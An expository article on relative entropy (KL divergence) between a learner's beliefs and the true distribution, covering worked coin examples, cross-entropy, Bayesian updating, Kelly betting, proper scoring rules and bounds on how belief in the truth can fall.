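# Relative entropy between a learner's beliefs and its environment, and how it falls as the learner updates

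## What relative entropy says about a learner's beliefs

Relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares a learner's probabilities with those of its environment. A learner is anything that assigns probabilities to its observations and revises them as more arrive, such as a weather forecaster, an animal or a statistical program. The environment is the probability distribution that generates those observations. The relative entropy is zero if the learner's probabilities match the environment's exactly, and positive otherwise. It equals the average extra surprise per observation that results from using the learner's probabilities instead of the environment's, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what was observed.

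Relative entropy is also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, after Kullback and Leibler (1951), whose *On information and sufficiency* extended Claude Shannon's definition of information to arbitrary probability distributions. They were interested in statistical inference, whereas Shannon had worked on compressing and transmitting messages. Abraham Wald had already used the same quantity in his work on sequential testing, without naming it.

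### A biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.8, and a learner believes the probability is 0.65. For each outcome, the ratio of the true probability to the believed one is calculated, and the logarithm of that ratio is multiplied by the true probability. The relative entropy is the sum of these products for heads and tails.

| Outcome | True probability | Believed probability | Log (base 2) of the ratio | Log times true probability |
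|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.300 | 0.240 |
| Tails | 0.2 | 0.35 | −0.807 | −0.161 |
| Sum | | | | 0.078 |

With base-2 logarithms, the relative entropy between the learner's belief and the truth is 0.078 bits. The column appears to add to 0.079 because its entries are rounded. Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats. One nat is about 1.443 bits, so the relative entropy is 0.054 nats.

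The tails row is negative because the learner overestimates the probability of tails, so it predicts tails flips better than someone who knew the coin's true probabilities. But heads comes up four times as often, and the learner predicts those flips worse, so its predictions are worse on average. The gap is tiny for one flip, but if the learner never updates its beliefs, it grows to 7.8 bits over a hundred flips. This means the true distribution gave the whole record more than 200 times as much probability as the learner did.

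Write p for the true distribution and q for the believed one. For outcomes that one can list, the general definition is

D(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

and for continuous outcomes, where p and q are probability densities, an integral replaces the sum:

D(p‖q) = ∫ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ) dx

Outcomes with p(x) = 0 contribute nothing to the integral. Since only the ratio of the densities enters the logarithm, the relative entropy is the same whether the learner measures temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Suppose daily temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and a learner has the spread right but puts the average 2 degrees too high. For two bell curves of equal spread, the relative entropy is the squared difference of the averages divided by twice the variance, which here is 4/8, or half a nat (about 0.72 bits).

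### Log loss, entropy and cross-entropy

When an event x happens, the learner's log loss is −log q(x), where q(x) is the probability the learner gave it. The loss is zero for an event the learner thought certain, 1 bit for one it gave even odds, and about 10 bits for one it gave one chance in a thousand. Psychologists and linguists call this number surprisal and use it to score how unpredictable a stretch of music or speech is, as *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* describes.

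Our learner's log loss is 0.621 bits on heads and 1.515 bits on tails. Heads comes up 80% of the time, so the average is 0.800 bits per flip. This average is the cross-entropy. Somebody who knew the coin would lose 0.322 bits on heads and 2.322 on tails, for an average of 0.722 bits. That smaller average is the entropy of the coin, the unpredictability that remains however much one knows about it. The difference between the two averages is 0.078 bits, the relative entropy again, and the match is no accident:

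cross-entropy = entropy + relative entropy

or −Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q). The identity is one line of algebra, and most of the practical use of relative entropy rests on it. The entropy belongs to the environment, and nothing the learner believes can change it. Any fall in cross-entropy that comes from better beliefs is therefore a fall in relative entropy of exactly the same size, as long as the environment stays put. A learner who had believed the coin fair would have had a cross-entropy of 1 bit per flip and a relative entropy of 0.278. Moving from 0.5 to 0.65 removes 0.2 bits from both.

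The textbook *Elements of Information Theory* (2006) presents the same identity in terms of codes. An ideal code for the true distribution p needs, on average, as many bits per outcome as the entropy of p. A code designed for q needs D(p‖q) more bits per outcome, on average, when the outcomes come from p. Relative entropy therefore measures the inefficiency of using q, and the number of wasted bits is the same whether counted as message length or as forecasting loss.

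### Why it is never negative

On a single tails the mistaken learner beat the expert. Could some mistaken belief beat the truth on average? It could not, and the proof needs only one fact about logarithms, which is that ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. (The line t − 1 touches the logarithm's curve at 1 and lies above it everywhere else.)

Set t = q(x)/p(x) for each outcome that can happen, and work in nats:

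−D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln( q(x)/p(x) ) ≤ Σ p(x) ( q(x)/p(x) − 1 ) = Σ q(x) − Σ p(x)

The sums run over outcomes with p(x) > 0. Over those outcomes p adds up to 1 and q to at most 1, so the right-hand side is at most zero and D(p‖q) is at least zero. For D to equal zero, every ratio q(x)/p(x) must equal 1. Then q agrees with p on everything that can happen, and has no probability left over for anything else. So D(p‖q) = 0 exactly when the two distributions are the same. (For densities, "the same" allows for differences on a set of outcomes with probability zero.)

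No false belief gives a learner a lower expected log loss than the true probabilities do, so it can minimise its expected log loss by finding out the true probabilities and stating them.

### Order matters, and the value can be infinite

Relative entropy behaves like a distance in some respects, but it is not symmetric. It is 0.078 bits when the true probability of heads is 0.8 and the learner believes 0.65, and 0.088 bits when the two probabilities are swapped. *Elements of Information Theory* gives a similar pair, with 0.2075 bits when the coin is fair and the learner gives heads a probability of one in four, and 0.1887 bits when these are swapped. Relative entropy also violates the triangle inequality. It is 0.078 bits from 0.8 to 0.65 and 0.066 bits from 0.65 to 0.5, but 0.278 bits from 0.8 to 0.5, nearly twice the sum of the other two.

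The order of the two distributions matters because relative entropy is an average over outcomes drawn from the first. The environment's true distribution should go first, since it determines how often each of the learner's mistakes comes up. Swapping the order can change the result a lot. In the temperature example, suppose the true standard deviation is 2 degrees and the learner has the right average but the wrong spread. The relative entropy is 0.81 nats if the learner believes the standard deviation is 1 degree, but only 0.32 nats if it believes 4 degrees. Both beliefs are wrong by a factor of two, but the overconfident one gives a higher relative entropy because the learner keeps encountering temperatures it had nearly ruled out.

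An extremely overconfident learner is certain that the coin always lands heads. It gives tails probability zero, but tails comes up one time in five, so the −log 0 term makes D(p‖q) infinite. The reverse error is much smaller. If the coin always lands heads and the learner thinks it is fair, the relative entropy is 1 bit. Evidence has the same asymmetry, since a long run of heads makes it increasingly likely that the coin is two-headed but never proves it, while a single tails rules it out.

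An infinite value reflects a real difference between calling an outcome very unlikely and calling it impossible. A learner who gave tails one chance in a million would be only 3.3 bits from the truth. With infinitely many possible outcomes, the value can be infinite even if the learner rules nothing out. For example, this happens when the truth is a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values fairly often, and the learner expects a normal distribution. The learner gives extreme values some probability, but so little that the average log loss is infinite.

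### Runs of observations

Learning takes more than one observation. Let μ stand for the environment's distribution over whole sequences and ξ for the learner's. The relative entropy between them splits into contributions from the separate steps, a result known as the chain rule:

D(μ‖ξ) over n observations = E(d₁) + E(d₂) + … + E(dₙ)

Here dₜ is the step divergence, the relative entropy from the true distribution of observation t to the learner's forecast of it, given all earlier observations. E is an average over the histories the environment might have produced before observation t, needed because a learner that updates its beliefs will make different forecasts after different histories. The sum on the right is the total divergence.

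This follows because the probability of a sequence, under both μ and ξ, is the product of the probabilities of each observation given the earlier ones. Taking the logarithm turns the ratio of these products into a sum of log ratios, one for each step, and averaging under μ turns each log ratio into an expected step divergence. For a learner stuck at 0.65, the expected divergence is the same at every step and totals 0.78 bits over ten flips. If a learner's total divergence stays finite however long the run, its step divergences must shrink towards zero on average.

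### Where the forecast comes from

So far the figure of 0.65 has come from nowhere. Bayesian learners, the main subject of the theory, get their forecasts from a hypothesis set, a list of candidate distributions, together with a weight for each candidate. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Suppose the learner considers just two possibilities, that the coin lands heads with probability 0.8 and that it is fair, and gives each a prior weight of one half. Its forecast for heads is the weighted average, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. In general the forecast is

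ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x)

where the sum runs over every hypothesis ν in the set. This is the predictive distribution, or Bayes mixture. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) interprets w(ν) as the learner's prior belief in hypothesis ν and ξ(x) as its subjective probability for the observation x.

After seeing x, the learner changes the weights by Bayes' rule:

new w(ν) = old w(ν) × ν(x) / ξ(x)

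A hypothesis gains weight if it gave the observation more probability than the learner's overall forecast did, and loses weight if it gave less. Dividing by ξ(x) keeps the weights summing to 1. After one heads, the weight on the true hypothesis becomes 0.5 × 0.8/0.65, or about 0.615. After one tails, it becomes 0.5 × 0.2/0.35, or about 0.286. A hypothesis that starts with weight zero stays at zero, because the rule only multiplies the existing weight.

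The forecast for the second flip is the same weighted average with the new weights. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that updating one observation at a time gives every sequence exactly the probability it would have had if the learner had mixed the hypotheses over whole sequences from the start. As a check, the total divergence between the mixture's probabilities for the four possible results of two coin flips and the true probabilities is 0.147 bits. The first flip accounts for 0.078 bits, which leaves an expected 0.069 for the second.

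### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The formula for D applies to any pair of distributions, and a Bayesian learner has distributions over what it will observe and distributions over hypotheses. Writers use phrases like "the divergence between the learner and the world" for at least three different numbers.

**Step divergence** compares the true probabilities for the next observation, here a flip, with the learner's forecast. For our learner, it starts at 0.078 bits.

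**Belief divergence** is the relative entropy from a distribution that puts all its weight on the true hypothesis, μ, to the learner's current weights over hypotheses. It equals −log w(μ), where w(μ) is the weight the learner currently gives to μ. Our learner initially gives the true hypothesis a weight of one half, so its belief divergence starts at 1 bit. The definition requires a hypothesis set in which single hypotheses can have positive weight. If the learner spreads its belief smoothly over every bias between 0 and 1, no single bias has positive weight, so −log w(μ) is infinite from the start.

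**Information gain** is the relative entropy from the learner's new weights to its old ones, D(new‖old). The formula doesn't include the environment's distribution.

Step divergence and belief divergence can differ greatly. If we replace the fair-coin hypothesis with one on which heads has probability 0.79 and keep the weights equal, the belief divergence is still 1 bit, because the learner has no idea which of its two hypotheses is right. But its forecast is 0.795, so the step divergence is only about 0.0001 bits. The doubt hardly matters to someone who only wants good forecasts, though it does matter to a scientist who cares which hypothesis is true. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* takes the forecaster's view, treating prediction of the next symbol as the goal and the identity of the environment as beside the point.

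Information gain is the quantity most likely to mislead, because its name suggests progress, but it can be large even when the learner's beliefs move away from the truth. Suppose the first flip in the example with the original pair of hypotheses comes up tails, the less likely result. The weight on the truth drops from 0.5 to 0.286, belief divergence rises from 1 bit to 1.81, and the step divergence for the next flip rises from 0.078 bits to 0.150. The information gain is still 0.137 bits. Heads would have moved the learner towards the truth, but the information gain would have been only 0.039 bits.

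Information gain also differs from log loss. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* splits the log loss on an observation into the information gain and a remainder, which is the average log loss of the hypotheses on that observation, weighted by the new beliefs. Our learner's log loss on tails was 1.515 bits, of which 0.137 was information gain and 1.378 was the remainder. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* retells an example from Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi in which a television shows static. Any particular pattern of random dots is very improbable, so the log loss is very high on every frame. But once the viewer has accepted that the screen is showing static, another frame barely changes the viewer's beliefs, so the information gain is close to zero.

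Papers differ on whether the new or the old belief comes first in information gain. *Relative Entropy in Biological Systems* (Baez and Pollard, 2015) puts the new belief first, as we do here. In its example, someone who believes a coin is fair learns that it landed heads and gains 1 bit. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022), which compares 18 measures from neuroscience and psychology, follows an older convention called "Bayesian surprise" and puts the old belief first. When our learner sees tails, that order gives 0.146 bits instead of 0.137. In the fair-coin example it gives infinity, because the new belief gives tails zero probability and the old one did not.

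## Why use relative entropy and not another distance

Relative entropy has the advantage of measuring a practical loss, which can be read as the extra bits it takes to store a record or the growth that a bettor gives up. Other measures of how far apart two distributions are have different advantages. The sum of the squared differences between the probabilities, for instance, is simpler and never infinite.

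### Code length

Suppose a weather station records each day as sunny, cloudy, rainy or snowy, and the true probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. It can store these as the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can split a string of digits back into days. Each codeword's length is minus the base-2 logarithm of its outcome's probability, and the average length is 1.75 bits a day, which is the entropy of the weather. A clerk who thinks the four kinds of day are equally likely would give each a two-digit codeword and so use 2 bits a day. The extra 0.25 bits is the relative entropy from the true probabilities to the clerk's.

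Most probabilities are not powers of one half, and no codeword for a single coin flip can be shorter than one digit. Coding long blocks of flips together avoids both problems. For the coin that lands heads with probability 0.8, a thousand flips take about 722 bits with a code for the true probability and about 800 with a code for 0.65. The code for the true probability needs about 722 bits because nearly all the probability falls on about 2⁷²² typical sequences, those with close to 800 heads, which are roughly equally likely, and specifying one of them takes about 722 bits. *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (2010) connects entropy to compression and to this count of typical sequences, and treats relative entropy as a loss added to the entropy.

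### Betting

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, asked how fast a gambler's money can grow if he reinvests everything he wins. He measured growth by the average base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the money changes each round, so a growth rate of 1 bit means the money doubles every round.

Bets on the same coin pay even odds, so a dollar on the winning side returns two. Each bettor divides all his capital between heads and tails in proportion to his beliefs.

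| Believed probability of heads | Wealth multiplier after heads | Wealth multiplier after tails | Growth, bits per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (true) | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.278 |
| 0.65 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.200 |

The gap is 0.078 bits, the relative entropy between the second bettor's belief and the truth. It compounds with each flip, so after a hundred flips with 80 heads, one dollar has grown to about $235 million for the first bettor and about $1 million for the second.

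Betting on both sides looks wasteful, but at even odds the money on tails cancels an equal amount on heads. The first bettor is in effect staking 60% of his capital on heads and keeping 40% in his pocket. Kelly showed that no other fixed fraction gives faster growth. He also found that if the bookmaker takes no cut, the best division of the money is the same whatever the odds: the gambler should bet his beliefs and ignore the posted prices. (With a cut, the best bets depend on the odds as well.) Even without a cut, the odds affect how much he makes. In that case one can read them as a probability distribution, and Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim (2025), in *A resource theory of gambling*, write Kelly's result as

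growth rate = D(truth‖odds) − D(truth‖bettor's belief)

At even odds the first term is 0.278 bits. If the odds instead imply a 75% chance of heads, the term falls to 0.010 bits, and the bettor who believes 0.65 loses nearly 5% of his money in a typical round. He makes money in the long run only if his beliefs are closer to the truth, in relative entropy, than the bookmaker's odds are.

Relative entropy exactly equals the growth lost to mistaken beliefs only when a gambler reinvests his winnings over a long run of bets. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not his winnings. He should put the dollar on the outcome with the highest expected return. At even odds he should bet on heads whether he believes its probability is 0.65 or 0.8, so this mistake does not reduce his expected return. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that maximising the expected logarithm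 of wealth reflects only one attitude to risk. A gambler who stakes everything on heads each round has a higher expected wealth than Kelly's, although the first tails ruins him. Kelly argued that in a game without end, his gambler will with probability one get ahead of anyone who bets a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead. For a limited number of rounds, Arcos and colleagues find that the best strategy depends on how much risk the bettor will accept, and that the achievable growth depends on other members of the Rényi divergences, the family that includes relative entropy.

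### Proper scoring rules

Forecasters often receive a penalty for each forecast once the outcome is known. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the probability a learner announced for heads and the outcome, counted as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A learner who knows that heads has probability 0.8 and announces q expects a penalty of 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q, or 0.8 − 0.6q. This is lowest at q = 1, so the learner does best by announcing 1 instead of 0.8.

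Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster can never expect to do better by announcing something it doesn't believe, and strictly proper if any dishonest forecast has a worse expected score than the honest one. Log loss is strictly proper because relative entropy is never negative and is zero only at the truth. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is also strictly proper. It is the sum of the squared differences between the announced probabilities and the outcome, with 1 for what happened and 0 for everything else. For our coin, the expected Brier score is 0.32 for a learner who announces 0.8 and 0.365 for one who announces 0.65. The difference, 0.045, is the squared distance between the two forecasts, 0.15² + 0.15².

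Every proper score has its own divergence, which is the extra penalty a forecaster receives on average compared with someone who knows the truth, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) explain in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. The divergence of the log score is relative entropy, and that of the Brier score is squared distance. Given enough outcomes, either score can show which of two forecasters is closer to an unknown truth, because the environment contributes the same amount to both forecasters' average penalties. Relative entropy is the only f-divergence that comes from a proper score. The f-divergences average some function of the ratio between two distributions, and they include such well-known distances as the Hellinger distance and total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences.

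The log score also has a property that the Brier score lacks when there are three or more outcomes. It depends only on the probability the learner gave to the outcome that occurred. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2011), in *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces*, restate the classic result of José Bernardo: with more than two outcomes, a score with this property is proper exactly when it has the form

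a(x) − λ ln q(x), with λ > 0

The term a(x) can vary with the outcome but not with the forecast, so it doesn't affect what a forecaster should announce, and only log loss remains, up to scaling.

McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, gives a short proof for smooth scores. Let f(q) be the penalty for giving the actual outcome probability q. With three outcomes, the expected penalty is

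p₁f(q₁) + p₂f(q₂) + p₃f(1 − q₁ − q₂)

If the score is proper, the expected penalty is smallest when the forecast equals the truth, so both derivatives are zero there and p₁f′(p₁) = p₂f′(p₂). The third outcome can take up whatever probability is left over, so this equation must hold for any two positive numbers that add up to less than 1. Then x f′(x) must be constant, so f must be a multiple of the logarithm, plus a constant. The argument fails with two outcomes, because the probability of one fixes the probability of the other. For example, the Brier penalty for a coin is 2(1 − q)², which also depends only on the probability q given to the actual outcome. McCutcheon also proves the result without assuming that f is smooth, as long as the penalty always falls when the actual outcome gets more probability.

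### Adding up over stages

Another argument for relative entropy starts from how errors should combine. In *A Bayesian Characterization of Relative Entropy*, Baez and Fritz (2014) consider a system whose state has some true distribution, and an instrument that reports only part of that state. A hypothesis assigns probabilities to the possible states behind each reading. Weighting these probabilities by the true frequencies of the readings gives a guess at the distribution of states, and Baez and Fritz ask how to measure the error in that guess.

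For example, suppose a day is dry with probability 0.5, drizzly with 0.4 and stormy with 0.1. A learner has a sensor that reports only "wet" or "dry", so it knows how often days are wet, but it wrongly assumes that half of wet days are stormy. Its guess is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), which is 0.139 bits from the truth. Suppose that without the sensor, the learner also believes that only a quarter of days are wet. Counting only wet and dry, this second error is 0.208 bits. With both errors, the learner's guess is (0.75, 0.125, 0.125), which is 0.347 bits from the truth, the sum of the two errors. Squared distance doesn't add up like this. The separate errors are 0.045 and 0.125, which sum to 0.170, but the combined error is 0.139.

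Baez and Fritz require four things of a measure of error, which can be any number from zero to infinity:

- The error of a two-stage process is the sum of the errors of its stages.
- If a coin flip decides which of two processes to use, the error is the average of the two errors, weighted by the coin's probabilities.
- The error is zero whenever the hypothesis leads to exactly the right distribution.
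- As distributions approach a limit, the error can suddenly drop at the limit but cannot suddenly rise. (This allows for infinite values, which disappear if the troublesome outcome has true probability zero.)

Relative entropy provably meets all four conditions, and any other measure that meets them is a constant multiple of it. The constant depends on the choice of units. Squared distance fails the first condition, that errors add up over stages, but this theorem gives no reason to reject it to someone who sees no need for that condition. However, a learner receives its evidence in stages, so it's convenient for the total error to be the same however one divides the record.

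Bissiri and Walker (2012), in *Converting information into probability measures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence*, reach a similar conclusion about changes of belief. In their framework, each piece of information assigns a loss to every hypothesis. The learner picks new weights that keep the expected loss low without moving too far from the old weights, so it needs a way to measure the change. Suppose the learner gives two hypotheses equal weight and then receives two pieces of information, each of which assigns a loss of 1 to the first hypothesis and 0 to the second. If the learner uses the chi-squared distance, which is an f-divergence, the first hypothesis ends up with weight 0.258 when the information arrives one piece at a time and 0.25 when it arrives all at once. If the learner uses relative entropy from the new weights to the old, the first hypothesis ends up with weight 0.119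 in both cases. Bissiri and Walker prove that relative entropy is the only f-divergence that always gives the same weights whether the information arrives in pieces or all at once.

### How the distances compare

Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, collects inequalities that connect relative entropy to three common alternatives. With D in nats,

squared distance ≤ D, Hellinger distance ≤ D, absolute distance ≤ √(2D)

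Here the Hellinger distance is the sum of (√p − √q)² over the outcomes, and the absolute distance is the sum of |p − q|. If a learner's relative entropy goes to zero, its beliefs therefore approach the truth by all of these measures. The last inequality is also the first step in bounding how much a learner loses by acting on its forecasts.

The reverse doesn't hold. None of the three alternatives can exceed 2, while relative entropy can be infinite, so a small value of one of them doesn't limit D. The alternatives can therefore rank two mistaken beliefs differently than D does. Suppose three outcomes have true probabilities (0.90, 0.09, 0.01). Belief A is (0.80, 0.19, 0.01), and belief B is (0.90, 0.09999, 0.00001).

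| Measure | Our coin, 0.8 against 0.65 | Belief A | Belief B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy, nats | 0.054 | 0.039 | 0.060 |
| Squared distance | 0.045 | 0.020 | 0.0002 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.029 | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| Absolute distance | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Limit on absolute distance, √(2D) | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Belief A is closer to the truth by relative entropy (0.056 bits against 0.086 for belief B), but belief B is closer by the other three measures, and by a factor of 100 in squared distance. Belief B is almost exactly right about the two common outcomes, but it gives the rare one only a thousandth of its true probability.

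Which error is worse depends on what the beliefs are for. If insurance against the third outcome costs half a cent per dollar of cover, it's a bargain, because the cover is worth one cent. Someone with belief A would buy it, and someone with belief B would refuse. If a ticket that pays a dollar on the first outcome costs 85 cents, someone with belief B would rightly buy it, and someone with belief A would turn it down. More data doesn't settle disagreements like this because, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even after infinitely many observations. The only ranking all proper scores share is that nobody beats a forecaster who knows the truth.

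### The log score or the Brier score?

Some philosophers hold that accuracy is what makes beliefs good, and they try to derive the rules of rational belief from it. This requires a measure of accuracy, and philosophers have argued about which one to use. The Brier score has been more popular than relative entropy.

The most common complaint about the log score is that its penalties have no upper limit. The economist Reinhard Selten wrote in 1998 that under this score, giving zero probability to something extremely improbable is "an unforgivable sin" if that thing turns out to be possible. He also thought the score too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities, which people have little basis for estimating. McCutcheon replies that the penalties are mild for anyone who avoids zero. If an outcome given one chance in a trillion happens, the penalty is only about 40 bits. If a coin lands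 on its edge once in 100,000 tosses, a forecaster who puts the chance at 10⁻⁵⁰ loses on average only about 0.0015 bits per toss, because the outcome is so rare. McCutcheon considers an infinite penalty for zero fair, because someone who really gave an event no chance would accept any number of bets against it. The reply is less helpful for belief B, where the neglected outcome happens one time in a hundred and accounts for most of the divergence. Defenders of the log score have to accept that result as correct, and a bettor who reinvests his winnings would agree.

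Selten also wanted neutrality, meaning that if one of two theories is true, the error of the false one should be the same whichever it is. Squared distance meets this condition because it is symmetric, while relative entropy does not. Against this, McCutcheon describes two forecasters. One gives probability 1/2 to an event whose true probability is 1/4, and the other gives 1/4 to an unrelated event whose true probability is 1/2. Their squared distances from the truth are both 0.125. Suppose each forecaster also adopts the correct probability for the other's event and correctly treats the two events as independent. Over the four possible combinations, the squared distances become 0.063 and 0.078, so the forecasters are no longer equally wrong by this measure, though neither has made a new mistake. Their relative entropies, 0.189 and 0.208 bits, don't change.

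A deeper difference is that the Brier score, unlike log loss, depends on how a forecaster divides probability among the outcomes that didn't occur. In another of McCutcheon's examples, someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if it lands tails. Amy's probabilities for heads, tails with a six, and tails without a six are (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), and Beatrice's are (0.7, 0.15, 0.15). The coin lands heads, so nobody rolls the die. Their log losses are equal, but Amy gets the worse Brier score, 0.14 against 0.135, because she divided the remaining 0.3 less evenly.

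Don Fallis and Peter Lewis make a related argument against the Brier score, which Dunn (2018) describes in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*. A scientist assigns probabilities (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) to three hypotheses, the first of which is true. An experiment rules out the third, so her probabilities become (1/3, 2/3, 0). Her log loss falls from 2 bits to 1.58, but her Brier score gets slightly worse, from 0.875 to 0.889. Fallis and Lewis find it odd that eliminating a false hypothesis could make someone less accurate.

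Dunn answers that true evidence can mislead. In his counterexample, someone considers three true propositions and has probability 0.2 for the first and 0.806 for each of the others. She learns that the first is true, but because of how her beliefs are correlated, her probability for each of the other two falls to 0.03. Her probability that all three are true rises fivefold, so the log score over combinations of truth values improves. Dunn thinks the gain on the first proposition is plainly not worth the loss on the other two, and that the log score fails to reflect this because it doesn't measure how close a false hypothesis is to the truth. The Brier score over combinations does get worse, but it would get worse by the same amount if the third proposition were false, even though she would then have moved towards the truth on two of the three propositions.

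A defender of the log score can respond by scoring the three propositions separately. The learner's total log loss then rises from 2.9 bits to 10.1, which matches Dunn's verdict. So the example doesn't count against the logarithm itself, but it shows that the result depends on which questions one scores. Dunn proposes giving different questions different weights. *Accuracy and Verisimilitude* likewise argues that proper scores can give credit for being close to the truth.

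The positive arguments for the Brier score tend to assume the kind of distance that favours it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* describes one by Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew, which assumes that inaccuracy depends on ordinary geometric distance from the truth but gives no reason to prefer that distance to others. Another, by Marcello D'Agostino and Corrado Sinigaglia, assumes that inaccuracy depends on differences between probabilities. If one uses ratios instead, the argument allows a logarithmic measure. But that measure penalises only low confidence in truths, so a person who was certain of every proposition and also of its negation would get a perfect score. It therefore works only for people whose probabilities already add up to 1, and can't be used to explain why they should.

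It may not be necessary to pick a single measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most recent arguments of this kind rest only on the assumption that the score is strictly proper. Levinstein, in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, argues that the right score for a person depends on the decisions she expects to face, which fits the insurance and ticket examples above. McCutcheon rejects this kind of pluralism, partly because of how scores behave on compound questions. Suppose it rains in both New York and Tokyo, and one forecaster had given each city a probability of 1/2 while another had given 1/3 and 4/5. If the cities are independent, the second forecaster has the better Brier score when the cities are scored separately and the results added, but the first has the better score when the weather in both cities is scored as a single outcome. The second forecaster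 has the better log score either way, at 1.91 bits against 2. Forecasting sites also differ in the rule they use, with Good Judgment Open using the Brier score and Metaculus the log score.

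## What one Bayesian update does to the divergence

If a Bayesian learner's hypothesis set contains the truth, the next observation lowers its belief divergence by the step divergence on average. So the worse the learner's forecast, the further the next observation moves the learner towards the true hypothesis on average. A single observation can still move the learner away from the true hypothesis, and an observation can make the next forecast worse even on average.

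### The one-step identity

Suppose a learner gives the true hypothesis μ a positive weight w(μ) and then observes x. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight by μ(x)/ξ(x), where ξ is the learner's forecast. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives the new belief divergence:

−log new w(μ) = −log w(μ) − log( μ(x) / ξ(x) )

The belief divergence therefore falls by log(μ(x)/ξ(x)), which is a rise if the logarithm is negative. The environment produces x with probability μ(x), so the average fall is

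Σ μ(x) log( μ(x) / ξ(x) ) = D(μ‖ξ)

which is the step divergence. Poland (2006), in *Consistency Theorems for Discrete Bayesian Learning*, proves this for both discrete and continuous observations. It holds after any history, and the observations need not be independent of each other, because μ(x) and ξ(x) can both depend on everything that came before.

Take the coin that lands heads with probability 0.8, and the learner that gives equal weight to 0.8 and 0.5.

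| | Chance | Weight on the truth | Belief divergence, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flip | | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| After heads | 0.8 | 0.615 | 0.700 |
| After tails | 0.2 | 0.286 | 1.807 |
| Average after the flip | | 0.549 | 0.922 |

The average fall is 0.078 bits, the same as the step divergence. The second flip has an expected step divergence of 0.069 bits, so it lowers the average belief divergence to 0.853 bits. Belief divergence can't go below zero, so the average falls can't add up to more than its starting value. This limits how wrong the learner's forecasts can be over a long run.

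Relative entropy is never negative, so the expected belief divergence never rises. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian inference does not lead you astray…on average*, state this in terms of the logarithm of the weight on the truth, which on average is at least as high after an observation as before. The same is true of the weight itself, which rises from 0.5 to an average of 0.549 in the table. Both averages are over observations from the true environment. The learner can't calculate them because it doesn't know which environment is the true one.

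### Why single observations can mislead

As Poland notes, an observation moves the learner towards the truth only if the true hypothesis assigned it a higher probability than the learner's forecast did. With our coin, this happens on 80% of first flips. In other cases, it can happen much less than half the time.

Francetich and Kreps describe Alice, who is 90% sure that a die is fair. Her alternative is a loaded die that shows five with probability 1/5 and each other number with probability 4/25. Suppose the die is loaded. On average, four rolls out of five show a number other than five. Each of those numbers is slightly more likely with a fair die, so seeing one lowers her weight on the truth from 0.1 to 0.096. Seeing a five raises it to 0.118. Most rolls therefore move her away from the truth, but a five has a larger effect, and her belief divergence falls by an average of 0.0044 bits from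 its initial 3.32 bits. It takes about 577 rolls for the average log odds between the two hypotheses to reach zero, which corresponds to even odds.

Misleading observations can also come in a row. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) warns that a very unlikely sequence can take a Bayes mixture much further from the truth than one would expect. For example, suppose a coin is fair, but a learner starts with equal weight on the coin being fair and being two-headed. If the first ten flips all land heads, the weight on the truth drops to 1/1025, and the step divergence rises from 0.21 bits to 4.5 bits. The chance of such a run is only 1 in 1,024, however, and the first tails puts all the weight back on the truth.

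### A limit on how far the truth can fall

How likely is a learner to lose most of its belief in the truth at some point? The answer comes from the inverse of the weight, 1/w(μ). An observation x multiplies it by ξ(x)/μ(x), so its expected new value is

( 1/w(μ) ) × Σ μ(x) × ξ(x)/μ(x) = ( 1/w(μ) ) × Σ ξ(x) ≤ 1/w(μ)

The sums run over outcomes the environment can produce, and ξ gives these a total probability of at most 1. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. In the example with the 0.8 coin, the inverse weight starts at 2 and becomes 1.625 after heads or 3.5 after tails, so its expected value after the toss is exactly 2. The expected value would be lower if the learner gave some probability to outcomes that never happen.

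A supermartingale that can't be negative rarely grows to many times its starting value. For the inverse weight, this means:

The chance that w(μ) ever falls to a fraction δ of its starting value, or lower, is at most δ.

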